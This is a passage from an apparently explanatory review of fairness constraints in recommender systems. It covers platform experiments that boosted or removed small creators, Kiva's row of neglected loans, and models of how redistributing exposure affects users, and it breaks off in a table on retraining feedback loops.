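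But users choose these tools for themselves. When Pinterest announced body type ranges in 2024, for example, it described them as a way for people in eight countries to select which body types they see in searches for women's fashion and wedding ideas. The experiments, by contrast, tested a default that changes the page for people who have not asked for it. It is unclear from the 2026 calls for applications whether that default still applies to Related Pins.

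A filter changes exposure only on the pages of people who turn it on, and the 17-year-old who had to type "black" objected to having to ask.

### The people in the pictures and the people who post them

Both experiments measured who appears in the pictures, not which shops, brands and creators post them. A page can show a more balanced mix of people without helping any of the smaller shops, brands or creators.

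Suppose a large clothing brand supplies 16 of the 20 pictures on a page, all with light-skinned models. If it then photographs the same dresses on models from all four skin-tone ranges, the page can be perfectly balanced by a count of skin tones while the brand keeps its 16 places. A small label run by a Black designer that photographs its dresses on hangers gains nothing from the rule, because the software finds no skin tone in its pictures.

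The two kinds of exposure may overlap. A hairdresser who works mainly with Black customers probably posts many pictures of them, and would benefit if such pictures appeared more often. Quartz's *Pinterest introduces filter by skin tone to make its search more inclusive* similarly claimed that the site's earlier skin-tone filter gave exposure to creators who had not traditionally had "top billing in search". This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. To test it, the researchers would have to count impressions and saves for each account, and preferably website visits and sales too.

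Businesses used to qualify for Pinterest's Inclusion Fund if people from underrepresented communities owned and ran at least half of the company, or if at least 70 percent of their products came from sources that support those communities. In 2025, Social Media Today reported that Pinterest had replaced this rule with a requirement that applicants' content use its inclusive features. A business can now meet that requirement through the people in its pictures, regardless of who owns it.

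## What happens when small or overlooked providers are shown more?

Pinterest balanced the people in its pictures. Other companies have changed how much exposure providers get, usually by moving a group of providers up the ranking or removing a group from the candidates. Few of these changes had a target share, so they are better evidence of what extra exposure does than of whether a constraint would close a particular gap.

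### A boost for half a million small creators

In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analyse two experiments that a large Asian short-video platform ran in 2022. They define small creators as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99 percent of the platform's creators.

From 18 March to 1 April, the platform gave extra weight in its ranking to videos by 480,048 randomly chosen small creators. Another 480,353 small creators got no boost.

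| Outcome | Boosted creators compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Exposure | +266 percent |
| New followers | +290 percent |
| Videos posted | +5.9 percent |
| Days with a new video (creators who posted) | +2.9 percent |
| Replies to comments, per video (creators who posted) | +37 percent |
| Likes and comments, per view (creators who posted) | No clear change |

Exposure rose to 3.7 times the level of the other group and new followers to 3.9 times, so each view brought in about as many followers as before. The number of videos posted rose much less, with a 95 percent interval of about 3.5 to 8.3 percent, and four in five of the creators posted nothing during the two weeks.

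Hu and colleagues conclude that creators posted more without lowering the quality of their posts. The abstract of their 2024 conference version reports higher quality, which the full paper does not support. Likes and comments per view are a rough guide to quality because they also depend on who is watching. The platform counted only views above a minimum length, so people who immediately swiped past a boosted video didn't lower its score.

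The follower figure is an average of very unequal gains. One creator's new followers could have accounted for an eighth of the whole effect. About 1 percent of the small creators had already been getting 79 percent of the group's views, and the published estimates imply that these creators received 40 to 50 percent of the extra followers. Without the boost, they received roughly 25 to 37 percent of the group's new followers, so follower growth became more concentrated within the group. For the other 99 percent, the estimated gain was just short of statistical significance.

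Hu and colleagues also report that the more popular small creators increased their output most, which is true in number of videos. However, these creators had been posting far more to begin with, and their output rose by about 3 percent, compared with about 6 percent for everyone else.

A platform couldn't give every small creator a boost this large. If small creators together already had more than 27 percent of all views, multiplying their exposure by 3.7 would require more views than exist. In a general boost, small creators would also compete with one another for the extra attention. This experiment affected less than 1 percent of the platform's traffic, so the boosted creators could take views from a very large number of others.

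### Removing half of the small creators' videos

The creator experiment didn't measure how the boost affected viewers. The platform studied this in a second experiment, on 2–12 December 2022, by removing small creators' videos instead of boosting them. For 4.5 million viewers, it randomly removed half of these videos from the pool of candidates. Another 9.1 million viewers kept the full pool.

Viewers with the reduced pool watched for 0.33 percent longer. Small creators' videos seem to hold attention less well. Viewers watched at least 90 percent of a small creator's video in 16 percent of views, compared with 36 percent for other creators.

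But the overall result is fragile. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.61 percent. In the week before the experiment, the viewers who would get the reduced pool were already watching 0.25 percent more than the others. That difference could have been chance, but if it persisted during the experiment, it would explain most of the effect.

Viewers' responses also depended on how much they used the app. Hu and colleagues singled out the most active viewers, who make up 1.8 percent of viewers but account for 49.5 percent of views. Less active viewers watched about 0.4 percent more when small creators' videos disappeared, while the most active viewers watched about 0.1 percent less. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but the drop among the most active viewers is not significant by itself, with an interval from about −0.2 percent to slightly above zero.

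Hu and colleagues think that active viewers value variety. Active viewers with the reduced pool did watch fewer categories of video, but only about one fewer for every 16 viewers. A taste for variety may be part of the explanation, but such a small change is weak evidence for it.

One proposal is to show small creators, especially the more popular ones, more often to active viewers and less often to everyone else. This is expected to benefit viewers, creators and the platform, but it hasn't been tested. Less active viewers supply half of all views, so many small creators could lose more exposure than they gain. Favouring the most popular small creators would also widen the gap between them and the rest.

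### Leaving out some of the stars

*The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, describes an experiment that another video-sharing platform ran from 8 to 15 January 2021. The platform picked a random 15 percent of its most popular creators, fewer than 0.05 percent of all creators, and stopped recommending them to a tenth of its users. Another tenth served as the control group.

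Zeng and colleagues studied 100,000 of these users, who had all watched and posted videos in the previous month. Without the star creators, the typical creator recommended to them had about 26 percent fewer followers. The users watched 1.34 percent less and posted 2.71 percent more videos.

The extra videos came from the people whose recommendations had changed, not from the creators who replaced the stars. The experiment doesn't measure how the replacement creators responded or how small they were. Since 85 percent of the most popular creators remained available, many of the replacements may have been stars too.

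Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra posting. People who watched less had more time to make videos, and seeing creators who were less popular may have made success look more attainable. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The users' new videos got about as many likes, comments and shares as those of the control group, and their follower counts didn't change.

The sample also matters for the trade-off, because users of this kind post about 90 percent of the platform's videos but account for only 30 percent of its watching time. The result therefore covers most of the people who might post more, but leaves out most of the watching that the platform might lose.

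Zeng and colleagues looked for the best balance by building a model in which people divide their time between watching, posting and everything else. Recommending popular creators makes watching more attractive but posting less so, especially for people with few followers. In the model, a platform that values only watching time should recommend creators at the 99th percentile of popularity, the highest level the researchers allowed. If it also values new videos, the best single level for all users is the 94th percentile, which raises the platform's combined value by 5 percent. Choosing a different level for each of four types of user raises it by 7 percent. One of these types, which makes up a third of users, is shown creators around the 71st percentile.

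This gives little support for showing the most overlooked creators more, because a creator at the 94th percentile is still more popular than almost everyone else. The gains also depend on how much a new video is worth to the platform, which the company keeps confidential. When Zeng and colleagues used the model to reproduce their own experiment, it predicted a 3.5 percent rise in posting, compared with the actual 2.7 percent.

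### Why creators might post less when matching improves

*Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general reason why matching users well with content can discourage creators. In its model, creators compete for a fixed amount of attention by choosing how many videos to post, and the platform decides how strongly to favour the most relevant creator.

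Suppose a platform has one type of user and two creators. A's videos have a relevance of 0.8 and B's have a relevance of 0.6. If the platform is r times as likely to show one of A's videos as one of B's, then

A's share of attention = (r × A's videos) ÷ (r × A's videos + B's videos)

Each creator posts videos until the attention from one more would only equal the cost of making it. If that cost is the same for both creators, they post the same number of videos, and that number is proportional to r ÷ (1 + r)².

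| r | A's share of attention | Total videos (100 when r = 1) | Average relevance for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 100 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 75 percent | 75 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 90 percent | 36 | 0.78 |

When r is 9, A gets most of the attention anyway and B can gain little by working harder, so both make less effort. Users see more relevant videos at any moment, but the supply of new ones falls by almost two-thirds.

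Yao and colleagues proved that, when there is only one type of user, sharper matching always increases users' immediate satisfaction but, beyond some point, reduces total output. They found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 users and 200 creators, using invented preferences and film ratings. They then searched for the best amount of "exploration" (showing people less certain matches). Compared with almost always picking the closest match, the best settings raised a combined score for satisfaction and output by more than 20 percent. These settings gave more exploration to people with broad tastes, who lose less when a match is imperfect.

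The size of that gain depends on how much weight Yao and colleagues give to output. The model also assumes that creators keep to one subject and that the quality of their work doesn't change.

Creators can end up worse off when they produce more. In the example with A and B, suppose the total attention is worth 1. With an even split, each creator gets attention worth 0.50 and spends 0.25 making videos, which leaves each with 0.25. When r is 9, A keeps 0.81 after costs and B keeps 0.01. B does much better with the even split, but the two creators together keep 0.50 instead of 0.82 because they put more work into competing for the same amount of attention.

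The model fits the boost for small creators reasonably well, since each of their videos brought more attention and they posted more. It doesn't explain the experiment with the missing stars, because the users who posted more had not gained any exposure themselves. Yao and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, mention internal evidence from Instagram that creators post more when they get more views. The evidence also indicates that directing views to popular creators often discourages less popular ones, but a confidentiality agreement prevents Yao and colleagues from publishing the details.

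### More answers and more upvotes on Zhihu

The Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu changed its ranking for everyone on 5 December 2014. The new ranking relied less on an answer's existing popularity, which gave later answers a better chance of reaching the top. Zou (2026), in *When Rankings Get Fair*, compared activity just before and after the change.

Questions got more answers, and people wrote more answers per week. Writers also gained upvotes and followers faster, especially those who had joined more recently. The benefits spread more widely than in the short-video boost, where the more popular small creators gained most.

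But upvotes rose faster than bookmarks, which readers use to save an answer. For example, if an answer used to get 100 upvotes and 20 bookmarks and now gets 150 and 24, the ratio of bookmarks to upvotes has fallen from 0.20 to 0.16. Zou calls this upvote inflation and regards bookmarks as the steadier sign of quality. The ranking uses readers' votes to decide what to show next, so if upvotes no longer distinguish good answers as well as they did, a fairer ranking has made its own data less reliable.

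Another explanation is that the mix of answers changed. Newcomers might write more jokes and personal stories, which readers enjoy but have no reason to save. The ratio would then fall even if readers judged each kind of answer as before.

Zou uses a regression discontinuity in time, which tests for a sudden jump at the date of the ranking change. This separates the effect of the change from gradual growth, but no control group stayed on the old ranking. If something else on the site changed in the same week, its effects would be mixed in with those of the ranking.

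### Kiva's row of neglected loans

Kiva is a non-profit website where people lend money to borrowers, mostly in developing countries. It usually lists a loan request for 30 days. Most successful requests succeed within about four days, helped by extra promotion for new loans. After that, lenders' interest drops and stays low until the deadline approaches.

*A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation* (Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to help the loans stuck in the middle. Kiva trained 30 models, one for each day of the listing, to predict whether a loan would fail to reach its target that day. Each day it drew 100 loans at random, with better odds for those more likely to fail. It then showed the 20 of those most likely to fail in a row called "Spotlighted by Kiva".

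For 20 days in 2021, some visitors saw this row second from the top of the page, below their personal recommendations. For others, that position held a row of loans to groups of borrowers. That row had been the second most successful on the site, so it was a demanding comparison.

Logged-in visitors added 38 percent more loans to their baskets from the new row than the control group did from the groups row. Anonymous visitors added 126 percent more, though they started from a much lower rate and many were only browsing. None of the other nine rows changed significantly, and Kiva made the new row a permanent option.

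This is good evidence that lenders will choose neglected loans when a site displays them prominently. However, Kiva's fairness goal was to make funding times more equal, and Burke and colleagues don't report funding times. A visitor who adds a loan to the basket may not go on to pay. Even completed payments may not fund a loan fully, because a loan that needs 40 lenders and gains five still isn't fully funded. The total also doesn't show whether the additions were spread across all 20 loans or went mostly to a few appealing ones.

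Some borrowers lost exposure too. If the row of neglected loans cut a farmer's wait from 28 days to 15 but lengthened a weavers' group's wait from 3 days to 20, the delay would mostly have moved from one borrower to another. The comparison misses this because it counts only the new row's gains, not the effect on the group loans it displaced.

More data from the same experiment wouldn't solve the problem, because both groups of visitors were lending to the same pool of borrowers. Once a loan was funded, it disappeared for both groups, so each loan had only one funding time and nothing to compare it with. To measure the effect, Kiva would have to randomly choose which loans were eligible for the new row, compare how long eligible and ineligible loans took to fund, and check whether the eligible loans were drawing money away from the rest. Kiva estimated that promoting unlikely loans could fund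 about 2,000 more a year, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Finding the right viewers

A platform can also try to help overlooked providers by finding the people most likely to appreciate them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, built a system that does this for Kwai, Kuaishou's short-video app. It looks for users to match a new video, whereas an ordinary recommender looks for videos to match a user.

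The recommender that Chen, Liu and colleagues describe gives more weight to likes and comments than an ordinary recommender does, because creators can see them, and less to watch time, which creators can't see. It also has to predict who will open the app, since only about 30 percent of users do so on a given day, and it limits how many videos it assigns to each person. They report that the system significantly improved creators' experience.

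*Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes similar experiments on LinkedIn's feed, which directed more feedback to the members whose future posting depended most on it. The experiments benefited hundreds of thousands of creators without harming readers' experience. But the members who respond most to feedback are not necessarily those who get too little exposure, so this method can increase posting without reducing disparities in exposure.

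Better matching can also help little-seen videos even when fairness isn't the goal. *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026) reports a seven-day live test of a new retrieval method. Views rose by 279 percent for videos that had fewer than 5,000 views and fell by 2 percent for those with at least 100,000. Likes, shares and similar responses rose by 0.08 percent.

The percentages can differ this much because popular videos start with so many more views. If popular videos had 95 percent of all views and the least-viewed videos had 0.5 percent, a 2 percent loss at the top would free 1.9 percent of all views, and a 279 percent gain at the bottom would use only 1.4 percent. Many of the videos with few views were probably new, since exposure for the newest videos rose by 221 percent. Some of the gain may therefore have gone to new videos by famous creators.

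### Why users responded differently

In both video experiments that removed creators, the average user watched more when popular creators made up more of the feed. Watching rose on the platform that removed small creators and fell on the one that removed stars.

The result also depends on the system used for comparison. If a recommender chose videos perfectly for watching time, removing candidates could not improve its choices. If the increase after small creators' videos were removed is real, it suggests that the platform had been showing them more than was best for watching time. The platform may have been promoting them deliberately, or overestimating their appeal because it had little data on them. The old retrieval system in the seven-day test, by contrast, apparently missed little-seen videos that people liked. Kiva's new row replaced one that was popular but not personalized, which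 left more room for improvement than a feed already tuned to each viewer.

Removing exposure also differs from adding it. When the short-video platform deleted half of the small creators' videos at random, it lost good matches along with bad ones. A boost adds the videos that had just missed being shown, and a larger boost also adds videos ranked further down. The loss from raising small creators' exposure by 266 percent could therefore be much larger than the 0.33 percent from the removal test suggests.

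A direct test would have to vary what viewers see and which creators get the boost at the same time, which is hard to do without changing something else. If a platform isolates a tenth of its viewers with a tenth of its creators, those viewers can choose from only a tenth of the catalogue, and *The Price of Isolation* (2026) shows that the smaller catalogue itself reduces engagement.

The page layout also matters. Kiva's lenders could scroll past the new row to the other rows, which were unchanged. In a full-screen video feed, each recommendation fills the screen, so a poor match takes at least a few seconds of the viewer's time.

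People use these services for different reasons. Kiva's users want to help borrowers, so a row of people who might otherwise miss out suits them. Someone who opens a video app for a few minutes may just want something they are likely to enjoy, while a person who watches for hours has more time to find unfamiliar creators. A platform that measured only its average user would miss that difference, and one that applied the same boost for every viewer could miss it too.

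## What do users lose, and which users?

Most of the live tests so far report totals across users. Messages at LinkedIn, saves on Pinterest and watch time on the video platforms all changed by less than 2 percent, though Pinterest's data couldn't rule out a larger loss. But a total can stay steady while some users get much worse recommendations, and people can be dissatisfied with a service without using it less.

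### Why a lower score need not mean a worse list

A recommender without constraints searches for the list with the highest total relevance score. An exposure constraint rules out some lists. If it rules out the highest-scoring one, the constraint is binding, and the best remaining list scores lower or at best ties. A better algorithm can't avoid this, because every list that meets the constraint was already available without it.

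Users may lose less than the drop in score, or nothing at all, because the score only estimates what they value. If a system scores song A at 0.80 and song B at 0.77, a constraint that moves B to the top lowers the top song's score by 0.03. But if such estimates are typically wrong by 0.05, the listener could easily prefer B. An item also often ranks first partly because the system overestimated it, so the true gap between first and second place tends to be smaller than the gap in scores.

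The score can also measure the wrong thing. Airbnb's booking score didn't account for the value of having different homes to choose from, so bookings rose when the company accepted somewhat lower scores to show more varied homes.

### When tastes differ, fairness can be free

Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024), use a simple model to work out when fairness to items leaves users worse off. The platform shows each user one item, drawn at random with probabilities the platform chooses. A user's result is the average value of what they see, divided by the value of their favourite item. An item's result is the value it brings to the users who see it, divided by the value it would bring if everyone saw it.

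The platform first calculates the best result it could guarantee to the worst-off item. It must then deliver a fraction γ of that guarantee while doing as well as possible for the worst-off user. The constraint is absent at γ = 0 and strictest at γ = 1.

In an example with two listeners and two songs, one listener values song A at 0.9 and song B at 0.1, and the other has the opposite tastes. If each hears their favourite, both listeners get their best possible result, and each song gets 90 percent of the value it would get if both listeners heard it. No other arrangement does better for the worse-off song, so even the strictest constraint leaves both listeners as well off as before.

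Now suppose both listeners value A at 0.9 and B at 0.1. Without a constraint, both hear A and nobody hears B. The strictest constraint has the platform play each song half of the time, so each listener gets

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

which is 56 percent of the 0.9 they had before. With γ at 0.5, the platform has to play B only a quarter of the time, and the listeners keep 78 percent.

Greenwood and colleagues prove a more general result that holds for any number of items when two types of user rank them in opposite orders. Under the strictest constraint, the worst-off user loses least when the two types are equally common, and loses more as one type becomes dominant. They conclude that a platform should apply a constraint to all its users together rather than separately within groups that share the same tastes.

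### Users the system has misjudged

The constraint can do more harm when the platform misestimates a user's preferences. Suppose again that both listeners value A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, but the second is new. The platform has no data on this listener, so it uses the average values from earlier users, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

Without a constraint, the mistake does no harm, because both listeners hear A. Under the strictest constraint, the platform has to play B to someone. It estimates that the new listener would get more out of B than the other listener would, and would lose less by missing A, so it plays B to the new listener five times in six and never to the other. The new listener gets 26 percent of their best result, although the platform estimates 72 percent. If the platform had known both listeners' tastes, each would have got 56 percent of their best result.

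In the general version, the platform knows the tastes of two opposite types of user and treats every new user as the average of the two. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, without a constraint, misjudging new users reduces the worst-off user's result by at most half. Under the strictest constraint, the worst-off user can lose almost all of it. New users then never see their favourite items, even though the platform is trying to protect whoever is worst off.

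Greenwood and colleagues tested whether this happens with real data by building a recommender for computer science papers on the preprint site arXiv. It compares the text of each paper from 2020 with the text of papers a researcher had posted earlier, and treats the similarity as the paper's value to that researcher. Without a constraint, more than 47 percent of the papers had practically no chance of being shown to anyone.

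When the model was run on samples of 200 papers and 500 researchers, the worst-off researcher lost fairly little until γ reached about 0.9, and then the loss grew steeply. The loss was larger when all the researchers in a sample had similar interests, as the theory predicts.

The result was different when a tenth of the researchers were new users, about whom the platform had no data. The worst-off user did badly even without a constraint, and adding one made little difference on average. The extra harm that the theory allows in the worst case therefore didn't appear in this test. The test is limited because text similarity only modestly predicted which papers researchers went on to cite, and no researcher saw the recommendations.

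### From one recommendation to ten

Most services show more than one item at a time. In *Equity by Design*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) tested lists of one, five and ten items on MovieLens film ratings, Amazon reviews and artificial data. With one item per user, fairness to providers barely reduced relevance for users. With ten, the strictest constraint lowered users' average relevance by 15 to 25 percent. Seputis and colleagues explain that a longer list already has to include items beyond the user's favourite, and the loss of relevance from redistributing exposure adds up over all ten places.

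Part of the result also comes from the definition of the strictest constraint, which guarantees every provider the same minimum number of places, set as high as the total number of places allows. The artificial data has 1,000 users and 1,000 providers, so each provider is guaranteed one place when users see one item and ten when they see ten. A niche artist may have only one keen listener, and a guarantee of ten places would then require showing the artist to less interested users. If the guarantee had stayed at one place, longer lists would have made it easier to meet, because the artist could take the tenth place on a fan's list instead of the only place.

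The MovieLens data has 943 users and 1,680 films. With one recommendation per user, some films can't be shown, so the highest possible minimum number of showings per film is zero. If the test used the full dataset, the constraint took nothing from users with single recommendations because it didn't require any film to be shown.

The losses with ten items still matter, but they occur when everyone gets almost equal exposure. In a smaller test on 500 users and 500 providers from the Amazon data, users kept about 95 percent of the relevance of their best ten items when the exposure guarantee was set to half its maximum. Seputis and colleagues also count every place in the list equally. On a real page, a system could put the added items near the bottom, where users would lose less and the providers would gain less.

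Users can even benefit when stock is limited. In simulated purchases, stricter guarantees often increased the share of stock sold, because popular items no longer sold out so early. The total value of sales rose too, but Seputis and colleagues warn that this gain reflects their assumption that less popular items have higher values.

### Guaranteed minimums and softer rewards

Biswas, Patro and colleagues, in *Toward Fair Recommendation in Two-sided Platforms* (2021), treat recommendation as a problem of dividing goods fairly. Their FairRec algorithm starts with as many copies of each product as the minimum number of lists it should appear in. Users take turns receiving their favourite among the remaining copies. The algorithm then fills any empty places with each user's best remaining choices. Taking turns limits how unequal the lists can be. A user may prefer someone else's list, but would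 not if its best item were removed.

One test used data on 11,172 people in New York and 855 local businesses, with 20 recommendations per person. An equal division would put each business in about 261 lists. When each business was guaranteed half that number, users kept on average 98.3 percent of the relevance of their best possible lists.

The model with two songs may explain why users lost so little in this test. Relevance was a business's average rating divided by its distance from the user, so different businesses scored highest for people in different parts of the city. Exposure was also less concentrated to begin with. The less-shown half of the businesses had 32 percent of it, compared with 5 percent when the scores came from a model trained on ratings, and 11 percent for artists on the music site Last.fm. Biswas and colleagues report small losses for users on those two datasets as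 well.

FairRec+, an extended version of FairRec, looks for cycles of envy among users. For example, if Ana prefers Ben's list and Ben prefers Ana's, the algorithm swaps the two lists. This reduced envy but raised the average relevance of users' recommendations only from 98.34 to 98.41 percent. In the worst case, the extra step's running time grows with the fourth power of the number of users, so twice as many users could take 16 times as long.

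Users don't necessarily lose less under a softer rule than under a guarantee. Biswas and colleagues also tested a method that adds a bonus to the scores of less-shown providers. Users lost more under this method than under FairRec, and many providers were still below the minimum. However, the bonus had the same weight as relevance, and users might have lost less with a smaller weight.

Methods that maximise a welfare function look better in the *FairDiverse* benchmark of computer games. One of them, Welf, divided places much more evenly than FairRec+ by the Gini coefficient, and gave up only one percentage point more of ranking quality. The Gini coefficient is a harsh test of FairRec+, which guarantees every provider a minimum and lets relevance decide the rest. Welf is the better choice for an even division, but FairRec+ suits a designer who mainly wants to make sure that no provider is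 left out.

### Why offline tests may exaggerate the loss

The studies of arXiv papers, longer lists and local businesses all use relevance scores to measure what users get. The unconstrained list therefore scores 100 percent by definition, and any change that affects the score counts as a loss. Biswas and colleagues point out that estimated scores contain noise and often popularity bias. If the scores are too low for lesser-known items, the measured loss from moving those items up is larger than the real loss.

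Tests based on clicks or plays treat items that the user never saw as irrelevant. If a constraint adds two new songs to a list and the listener would have enjoyed one, the test counts both as misses.

Offline tests can also understate what users lose. A system with little data on an obscure item may overrate it, and records of the old lists can't show how many poor suggestions a user would tolerate before leaving. Offline results are most useful for comparing methods under the same conditions, but researchers have to show people the new lists to find out what users lose.

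### What people choose and what they say

Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations*, tested film recommendations on 500 people, most of them young women from a Brazilian book review site. Participants rated at least seven films, saw ten recommendations and picked one to watch later. Some of the lists were calibrated, meaning the system matched the mix of films to the mix the person had rated. One version matched films by popularity and another by production budget. In the popularity version, if 30 percent of the films someone had rated were little known, about 30 percent of their recommendations should be too.

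Calibration replaced about 21 percent of the films, and about 20 percent of the people with calibrated lists (65 of about 330) picked one of the replacements. The replacements were therefore about as attractive as the films the system had ranked highest. With so few people, though, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 24 percent.

In the questionnaire, people with calibrated lists didn't rate the quality of their recommendations significantly lower than the control group did. But each group had only about 70 usable questionnaires, enough to reliably detect a difference of around half a standard deviation, so a smaller drop in ratings could have gone unnoticed.

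Perceived fairness followed a different pattern. The control group rated the system's fairness 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 7. The highest rating, 6.12, came from people who saw the same kind of uncalibrated list with a message saying that it might include lesser-known films and films with smaller budgets. A company could apparently make its system seem fairer by adding such a message without changing how it recommends films.

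Alves and colleagues conclude that calibration didn't affect perceived fairness unless the system explained it. Their figures are less clear, because calibrating for popularity without an explanation raised the fairness score to 5.97, significantly above the control group's. When asked what makes a recommender fair, most participants mentioned matching their tastes, and only a few mentioned giving smaller films a chance.

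Calibration didn't always help small providers. When the system calibrated by popularity, 15 of the 16 replacements participants chose were from the least popular category. When it calibrated by budget, only 3 of 17 were low-budget films, because matching the participants' own ratings also meant recommending more expensive ones.

The study also shows that offline tests can be poor predictors of what happens with real users. Tests on existing MovieLens data suggested that the first version of calibration would replace two films in ten. In a pilot with 365 people, it replaced fewer than one in ten, because the participants had rated a wider range of films than typical MovieLens users. Alves and colleagues had to change the method before running the main study.

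### Giving users a say

Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, tested more varied recommendations on the live MovieLens site. For six weeks in late 2022, 1,859 active users saw either the usual page, the page with an extra row of broad recommendations, or the page with that row and a slider for choosing how varied the row should be. The researchers grouped users by whether the films they had previously rated showed varied or narrower tastes.

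| Measure | Usual page | Broad row | Row with slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins per month, narrower tastes | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Films rated, varied tastes | 9.2 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| Films added to wish list per visit, varied tastes | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction out of 5, narrower tastes | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Satisfaction out of 5, varied tastes | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

People with narrower tastes logged in more often than people with varied tastes. Those with varied tastes rated more films but saved fewer to watch later, even though they reported being slightly more satisfied. Frequent logins can mean that someone enjoys the wider choice or is struggling to find a film, so engagement alone doesn't show whether users are better off.

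These results are only suggestive. Sun and colleagues report 14 differences between the interfaces at a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. With seven measures, two periods, two types of user and three pairs of interfaces, there were 84 possible comparisons, and chance alone would produce about eight such differences. The result for logins with the slider is the strongest and is unlikely to be due to chance, but the slider itself can't explain much of it, because people with narrower tastes used it less than once each on average.

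People don't always choose the more varied items they are shown. On Pinterest, saves of the less common body types rose much less than their exposure did. PI-adaptDiv, an algorithm by Timmers and colleagues, therefore targets consumed diversity, the variety in what people choose.

The system adjusts how much variety it shows, a little like cruise control adjusts a car's speed. The adjustment depends partly on the current gap between the target and the variety in the user's choices, and partly on the gap that has built up over time. Suppose the target is for three in ten of the videos a person watches to come from outside their usual subjects, but only one in ten does. The system shows more variety next time, and still more if the shortfall continues. Among the videos that add variety, it favours those the person is likely to pick.

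In simulations and an online experiment on a video platform, PI-adaptDiv significantly increased the variety of what people chose. This is better evidence of a change in behaviour than an increase in the variety of what they were recommended. It doesn't show that viewers were more satisfied. It also doesn't show that smaller creators gained, because a few large channels can cover many subjects.

### Who bears the cost?

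Even a small average loss can fall mostly on a few people. In *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018) tested this with ratings from about 1,000 MovieLens users. They re-ranked each person's top five films so that the lists together covered more of the catalogue. The share of films appearing in at least one list rose from 1.6 to 60.5 percent.

They then measured how unevenly this affected users. One measure was the share of each person's original top five films that stayed on the list. If one person keeps all five and another keeps three, the Gini coefficient for the two is 12.5 percent. Across all users, the coefficient rose from 0.2 to 20.1 percent, so some users had many more films replaced than others. When measured by predicted ratings, it rose much less, from 0.01 to 3.6 percent, because the model predicted that users would rate many of the new films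 almost as highly as the old ones.

Leonhardt and colleagues warn that the burden could also fall more heavily on some social groups than on others. For example, a shop might show its best-rated products to rich customers, who are likely to buy, and try out unknown products on poor customers.

A platform can also place the burden on the users who mind it least. Greenwood and colleagues discuss earlier proposals to show less popular items to users with flexible tastes. This keeps the total loss low, but the same users bear it every time, and they would get better recommendations by pretending to be pickier.

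Users with minority tastes can lose more than others. *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2023) first considers a rule that nobody's mix of content may differ too much from the average mix. Suppose 80 of 100 listeners like only rock and 20 like only jazz, and each person's share of either genre must be within 20 percentage points of the average. The platform does best overall by playing only rock to the rock fans and playing jazz to the jazz fans just a quarter of the time.

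Their alternative requires each person's chance of seeing a type of content to be at least a fraction γ of the average across all users. With γ at 0.5, the results for the same 100 listeners are as follows.

| Rule | Rock fans hear rock | Jazz fans hear jazz | Average match with taste | Jazz's share of all plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 20 percent |
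| Within 20 points of the average | 100 percent | 25 percent | 85 percent | 5 percent |
| At least half of the average | 90 percent | 60 percent | 84 percent | 20 percent |

Users lose almost the same amount on average under the two rules, so a test that reported only the average would not show how differently the loss is distributed. Under the first rule, jazz fans are the only users who lose anything, and jazz musicians lose three-quarters of their plays. The second rule spreads the loss across all users, though a jazz fan still loses four times as much as a rock fan.

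The second rule gives jazz musicians the same number of plays as they had with no rule, but spreads those plays over more listeners. Borgs and colleagues designed it to stop people from seeing only one kind of content. A platform that wanted more exposure for jazz would need a separate target.

In a test on 58 MovieLens users, the rule caused only minor losses, which were larger when users' tastes differed more. The model by Greenwood and colleagues shows the opposite pattern because its constraint requires finding an audience for every provider, which is easier when tastes are diverse. This rule requires showing every user some of everything, and users with diverse tastes lose more from that. The small losses are weak evidence that the rule does users little harm, since the test valued each film at the user's average rating for its genre. Someone who gives thrillers an average of 4 stars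 and romances 3.5 would lose little by this measure when shown a romance instead of a thriller, even if they never wanted to watch a romance.

Another approach is to protect the worst-served users directly. Seputis and colleagues grouped users by the kinds of films or products they liked. When the system maximised average relevance, or the relevance of the worst-off individual, some groups still got 20 to 40 percent less relevance than others. They then minimised conditional value at risk, which averages the losses of only the worst-served groups. This narrowed the differences between groups with little loss to the other groups. The method protects only the groups the designer defines, so someone with unusual tastes inside a well-served group could still get a poor list.

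## Do the gains last once the system learns from them?

A constraint also changes what the system learns. People play or buy some of the items it adds, and those choices become part of the data for the next model. That model may then rank the added items higher even without the constraint, or it may learn that people ignored them. Most live tests so far have lasted only days or weeks, which is too short to show much about which of these happens.

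### Three rounds of retraining

The feedback loop starts when a system ranks certain items near the top. People respond mostly to what they see, and the company trains the next model on their responses. That model gives high scores to items with many responses, so it ranks the same items near the top again.

Suppose a music service's data contain 60 plays of men's songs for every 40 of women's, although listeners like both equally. The model exaggerates the difference by dividing exposure in proportion to the square of each group's plays, a simple stand-in for popularity bias. Women then get

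40² ÷ (40² + 60²) = 31 percent of the exposure

Listeners play what they see, so women also get 31 percent of the new plays. If the next model learns only from those plays, it gives women a 16 percent share. The table compares this decline with the results under two guarantees. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the share the model would give women by itself and the second is their share after the rule.

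| Round | No constraint | At least 40 percent | At least 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 → 40 | 31 → 50 |
| 2 | 16 | 31 → 40 | 50 → 50 |
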